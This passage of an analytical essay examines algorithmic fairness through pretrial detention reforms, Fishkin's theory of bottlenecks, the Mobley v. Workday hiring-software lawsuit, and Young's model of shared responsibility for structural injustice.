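If the answer to both questions in the diagnosis is no, Green is content with the formal criteria. Otherwise, Green considers two kinds of reform. The *relational response* comes before the decision and reduces the disparity that hierarchy produced. The *structural response* comes after it and reduces what people lose when a decision goes against them. In college admissions, fairer school funding would be a relational response, while making it easier to live comfortably without a degree would be a structural one.

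### The three steps in pretrial detention

Green argues that the racial gap in reoffending reflects hierarchy and that jail deepens it. As a relational response, Green suggests wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing, citing research that each reduces crime. Legislators could also decriminalise behaviour that earlier governments criminalised to control minorities.

The structural response is to detain fewer people and do less harm to those detained. Green reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending. Courts could also respond to a high risk score with practical help. Some programmes offering such help have improved defendants' well-being and reduced reoffending.

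Green considers algorithms only after these reforms. Some could support the reforms, for example by speeding up the clearing of old criminal records or directing help to high-risk defendants. Designers could also redefine "risk" to include the harm that detention does to defendants and their neighbourhoods. But Green expects many algorithms to be unnecessary or even damaging.

It makes sense to leave this question until last, because money spent on prediction is not available for other uses. Suppose a city has $1 million for rent support at $5,000 per family. Using a simple rule, it can support 200 families, of whom 150 are in serious need. If it spends $200,000 on a model that finds needy families, it can support only 160, and 150 of those, or about 94 percent, would have to be in serious need to match the simple rule. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain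 conditions, expanding access does more good than improving targeting.

### Whether this escapes the impossibility result

Green says that these reforms offer an escape from the conflict between separation and sufficiency. The mathematics supports part of this. The imperfect tool in the first section had a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 40 percent in both groups. If those figures stay fixed and group A's base rate falls towards group B's 25 percent, the gap in false positive rates shrinks:

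| Group A's base rate | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 40% | 13.3% | 26.7 points |
| 40% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 13.3 points |
| 30% | 17.1% | 13.3% | 3.8 points |
| 25% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0 |

Partial reform helps, since the first ten points halve the gap. But a judge with a hearing this afternoon still faces base rates of 50 and 25 percent. Green limits the strict impossibility to satisfying every criterion when making decisions about individuals in an unequal society, which is the judge's situation. "Escape" therefore describes where reform could lead, but it gives the judge no basis for choosing which criterion to give up in the meantime.

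Equal base rates are also a poor goal in themselves. If police arrested more people from group B until its recorded base rate reached 50 percent, an imperfect tool could satisfy both criteria, but nobody in group A would be better off.

The structural response leaves the conflict in place but can make it matter less, and much sooner. Cutting the jail time in the first section's example from 30 days to 3 would reduce the average time served by people who would not reoffend from 12 days to 1.2 in group A, and from 4 days to 0.4 in group B. The error rates would be as unequal as before, but the gap in average time served would fall from eight days to less than one. This is the more useful half of Green's proposal for anyone in office today, because a judge can't rebuild the schools, but local officials can rewrite the policy that links risk scores to conditions of release.

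One study suggests that decisions about detention should change substantially. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention is justified only for someone who poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. Hypothetical choices are a shaky basis for an exact cutoff, but the question usefully makes respondents weigh a defendant's liberty as if it were their own.

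### What judges did in Kentucky

The effect of a new policy also depends on the officials who apply it. Green notes that risk tools have not produced the expected increases in pretrial release, largely because of how judges respond to them. Stevenson's 2018 study, which Green cites, examined more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Release rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

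White defendants gained more than Black defendants because of the regional differences described earlier. For example, a hypothetical state with two counties introduces scores, and the release rate then rises by 20 percentage points for everyone in the rural county and by 5 points for everyone in the urban one.

| | White defendants | Extra white releases | Black defendants | Extra Black releases |
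| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rural county | 900 | 180 | 100 | 20 |
| Urban county | 600 | 30 | 400 | 20 |
| Whole state | 1,500 | 210 (14%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |

The gap in this example appears because the judges who respond most to the scores have mostly white defendants. No judge treats Black and white defendants differently, and the tool could be the same everywhere. Training judges to avoid racial bias would therefore not close the gap, but a statewide rule on what defendants with low scores are entitled to might. Green puts more weight on judges who respond to scores in punitive and racially biased ways, a problem that would call for monitoring individual decisions. Both problems could exist in the same state. Green suggests testing how people use a tool's advice before a court adopts it, though an experiment with a few volunteers could easily miss a difference between regions.

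Illinois changed the decision itself by ending cash bail in September 2023. Judges now release defendants, with conditions if necessary, unless a prosecutor asks for detention and justifies it at a hearing. This removes one inequality of standing, between defendants who can pay for release and equally risky defendants who can't. Jail populations fell in the first year, and crime did not surge as opponents had predicted. But crime was falling in much of the United States at the time, so comparing Illinois before and after the law can't separate the law's effect from the national trend. Comparing Illinois counties with similar counties in states that kept cash bail would give better evidence.

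### The warrior society

Green takes the structural response from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, whose theory of opportunity starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In an imaginary society, warriors get the best food, housing, pay and esteem. Everyone enters a contest at 16, and the strongest, bravest and cleverest fighters become warriors.

Jain and colleagues add an algorithm that picks the winners using only traits relevant to fighting. It still favours warriors' children, who have eaten better and trained since they were small. The society could give other children bonus points, but some warriors' children would then lose their places, and they would object.

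Even if all children went to the same warrior academy from birth, so that the contest was as fair as possible, a gifted musician who can't throw a javelin would still have no route to a good life. Fishkin objects to having only one route, however fairly the society decides who may take it.

Fishkin calls such a narrow place a *bottleneck*. Its *severity* depends on how many people and opportunities it affects (*pervasiveness*) and on whether it is an absolute bar or only a preference (*strictness*). The warrior contest is as pervasive and strict as a bottleneck can be. A typing test for one clerical job may be just as strict, but people who fail it can apply elsewhere. Fishkin wants a society with several kinds of valued life, several routes to each, and several authorities deciding who gets through.

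Jain and colleagues call their version *algorithmic pluralism*. It exists when people can pursue many kinds of life without any algorithm, or group of algorithms, shutting them out of most opportunities. On their view, having different models, criteria, procedures or decision-makers is valuable only if it gives different kinds of people real chances. They illustrate this by imagining a rich society where a single algorithm ranks everybody. The top 99 percent get comfortable lives and a free choice of work, and the algorithm changes every year so that a different 1 percent lose out. They think this society has the pluralism that matters, even though it has one decision-maker and one criterion.

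### Whether severity should come first

A bottleneck can also be more or less *legitimate*, depending on how good the reasons for it are. Jain and colleagues think illegitimacy is enough to justify intervening, but that severity should take priority because reformers can't fix everything at once. A severe bottleneck can ruin lives even when there are good reasons for it, whereas a mild one does little damage whatever the reasons. Severity is also easier to establish, because an observer can see it in the pattern of outcomes without first settling which inequalities are unjust. Jain and colleagues treat relational harm as a defect of legitimacy, so it comes second to severity. They criticise Green for not saying whether severity or legitimacy should come first.

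Their argument is convincing for a regulator choosing between a biased question at one small firm and a screening tool that keeps the same people out of a whole industry. It works less well as a general ranking, because severity is itself partly relational. The hiring manager in the second section dominated applicants largely because the firm was the only employer of technicians in the area. If five other firms were hiring, the manager's whims would matter much less. Reducing severity is one way to reduce domination, so only the other two kinds of relational harm, inherited disparity and lowered standing, rank second.

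The society with the annual ranking shows that the number of decision-makers matters even when the outcomes are good, which the theory leaves out. Each person there knows that one authority could put them in the bottom 1 percent next year, and that they would have no one else to turn to. Pettit would say that this authority dominates all of them, including the 99 percent who are currently comfortable, unless they can hold it to account.

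The order of changes should also depend on how long each one takes. A firm can delete a demeaning question in an afternoon, whereas opening new routes into an industry may take a decade. Delaying the quick change until the larger one is finished has no benefit.

### Many employers, one vendor

Jain and colleagues apply the theory to employers that buy screening software from the same few companies. They cite a report that more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 use the same resume-screening service.

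Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20 percent of them. If the five programs make unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.032 percent, so about three people get no interview. If all five employers use the same program with the same settings, 2,000 people get no interview. Each employer's error rate is 20 percent in both cases, so an audit of one employer would not reveal the difference. Real programs make partly similar mistakes, so the number is likely somewhere in between.

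Jain and colleagues give the example of software that rejects anyone with a gap in their employment history. One firm may see no problem with this, but if every firm does it, people who stopped work to care for a child can't find work again. They want the EEOC to collect data across firms and find out who keeps being rejected. That looks unlikely while the agency is retreating from disparate impact. They also suggest that employers choose some applicants at random. If each of the five employers interviewed a random tenth of the people its software rejected, an applicant the shared program had rejected at all five would have a 41 percent chance of getting at least one interview.

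*Mobley v. Workday* may show how courts deal with a shared vendor. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. He alleges that the company's software discriminates by race, age and disability. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

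According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) then allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday objected that employers use its features differently. Judge Rita Lin answered that the alleged use of one recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants was a "unified policy", so thousands of rejections by separate firms could raise a common question. The ruling concerned who may sue together, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go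 Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as a "low bar".

Hoff (2026), in *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, reports that the judge let claims under California law proceed in June 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday asked the judge to refuse those classes and break up the age group, arguing that no evidence shows its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

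The dispute is partly about how severe the bottleneck is. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that Workday told the court that about 1.1 billion applications had been rejected on its system. That figure counts applications, not people, and includes any that a recruiter rejected without AI. Workday says that each customer decides whether to switch the features on, and that recruiters make the final choice. It also says that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers covered by the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled one of the disputed features.

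Workday adds that the plaintiffs got rejections or no reply from both kinds of employer. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference, because most people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected everywhere. A better test would include all applicants, even the successful ones, and compare how similar people fared with the features on and off.

A victory for the plaintiffs would address only part of Jain and colleagues' concern, because the claims depend on age, race, sex and disability. If a shared program rejects someone everywhere because of an odd job title unrelated to any protected group, that person has a serious complaint about the severity of the harm but probably no discrimination claim.

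### Who has to act

In its court filing, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Many researchers limit developers' responsibility in a similar way. Green finds that researchers studying fairness in risk assessment set structural reform aside from the start and treat racial disparities as outside developers' responsibility.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues against this with a story much like Young's about Sandy. Mandy is a low-paid single mother of two in a city where a technology company's arrival has driven up rents. Her landlord evicts her to renovate, and she applies for a bank loan, which the company's algorithm now allocates. Under public pressure, the company has made the algorithm satisfy a fairness criterion. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has put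 social justice into practice, but she still can't afford the rents and is now in debt.

Mandy's story shows that a loan is a bad remedy for high rents, and that the company was praising itself for the least important thing it could change. But Kasirzadeh goes too far in concluding, as a general claim, that a fair allocation may have no wider social significance while the source of the injustice remains. If the algorithm had refused Mandy because of her race, she would have had a separate and serious complaint, whatever the rents were.

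To decide who should change the rest, Kasirzadeh turns to Young's *social connection model*. Legal liability looks back for someone who caused a harm. Young's model looks forward, and gives everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice some responsibility for changing them, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. How much a person should do, and what, depends on four considerations, which apply to shared hiring software as follows:

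- *Power* is the ability to change the process. Workday designs the features, and employers decide whether to use them.
- *Privilege* gives people who do well out of the arrangement more to spare for changing it. Employers that save money on recruiters could pay for a proper review of rejections.
- *Interest* gives the people with most to gain a reason to press for change, and here that means the rejected applicants.
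- *Collective ability* makes some groups better placed to act than individuals are. A union could demand figures from an employer that would ignore a single applicant.

Young expects little more from people in weak positions than to organise and put pressure on those with more power, so asking victims to act may be less unfair than it seems.

There is a reasonable case for the narrower view of developers. They know their tool better than anyone and can test it, and a customer can hold them to a specification. Narayanan also points out that technologists who build a public system lack the authority to choose its values. A vendor that quietly adjusted risk scores to make up for a city's housing history would exercise the kind of unaccountable power that critics object to.

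That is a good argument against developers secretly building their own politics into a tool, but it doesn't excuse them from acting openly. A vendor can tell a county that its scores are not accurate enough to justify jailing anyone, or refuse to sell them for that purpose. Kasirzadeh adds that computer scientists are also citizens, with the same duty as others to work against injustice outside their jobs.

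The main weakness of Young's model is that it doesn't specify how much each participant is obliged to do. When everyone shares a responsibility, each can easily leave it to the others, and Young recognises that participants often deny that they are responsible. The law can help by turning parts of this responsibility into definite duties. For example, the ruling that a vendor may be the employers' agent stops vendors and employers from shifting responsibility to each other. A legislature could go further and require vendors to report which features each customer turns on, which the parties in the Workday case are still arguing about after more than three years.

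### Help now and reform later

People who work on algorithmic fairness sometimes told Narayanan that changing public opinion takes too long and marginalised communities have waited long enough. The same worry applies to Green's relational response. A child born in a better-funded district in 2026 will turn 18 in 2044, and better schools will not help defendants jailed before then.

Others fear that quick repairs will delay deeper ones. Narayanan calls fairness corrections to hiring software "a bandage for a bandage", because the software already distracts employers from their inability to pick good workers. But Narayanan concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements hold back larger reforms. Without evidence that they do, the known harm to people in jail or out of work should count for more than a possible delay to those reforms.

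Green's method allows for this. Green recommends a set of partial reforms, each worth having by itself, and borrows the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's test of whether a reform is desirable, would work, and could win enough support. A quick repair is most worthwhile when it also makes the next reform easier to win. For example, if a state published release decisions by county and race, defence lawyers could immediately use the figures at hearings, and campaigners could use them to show legislators where judges were ignoring the policy.
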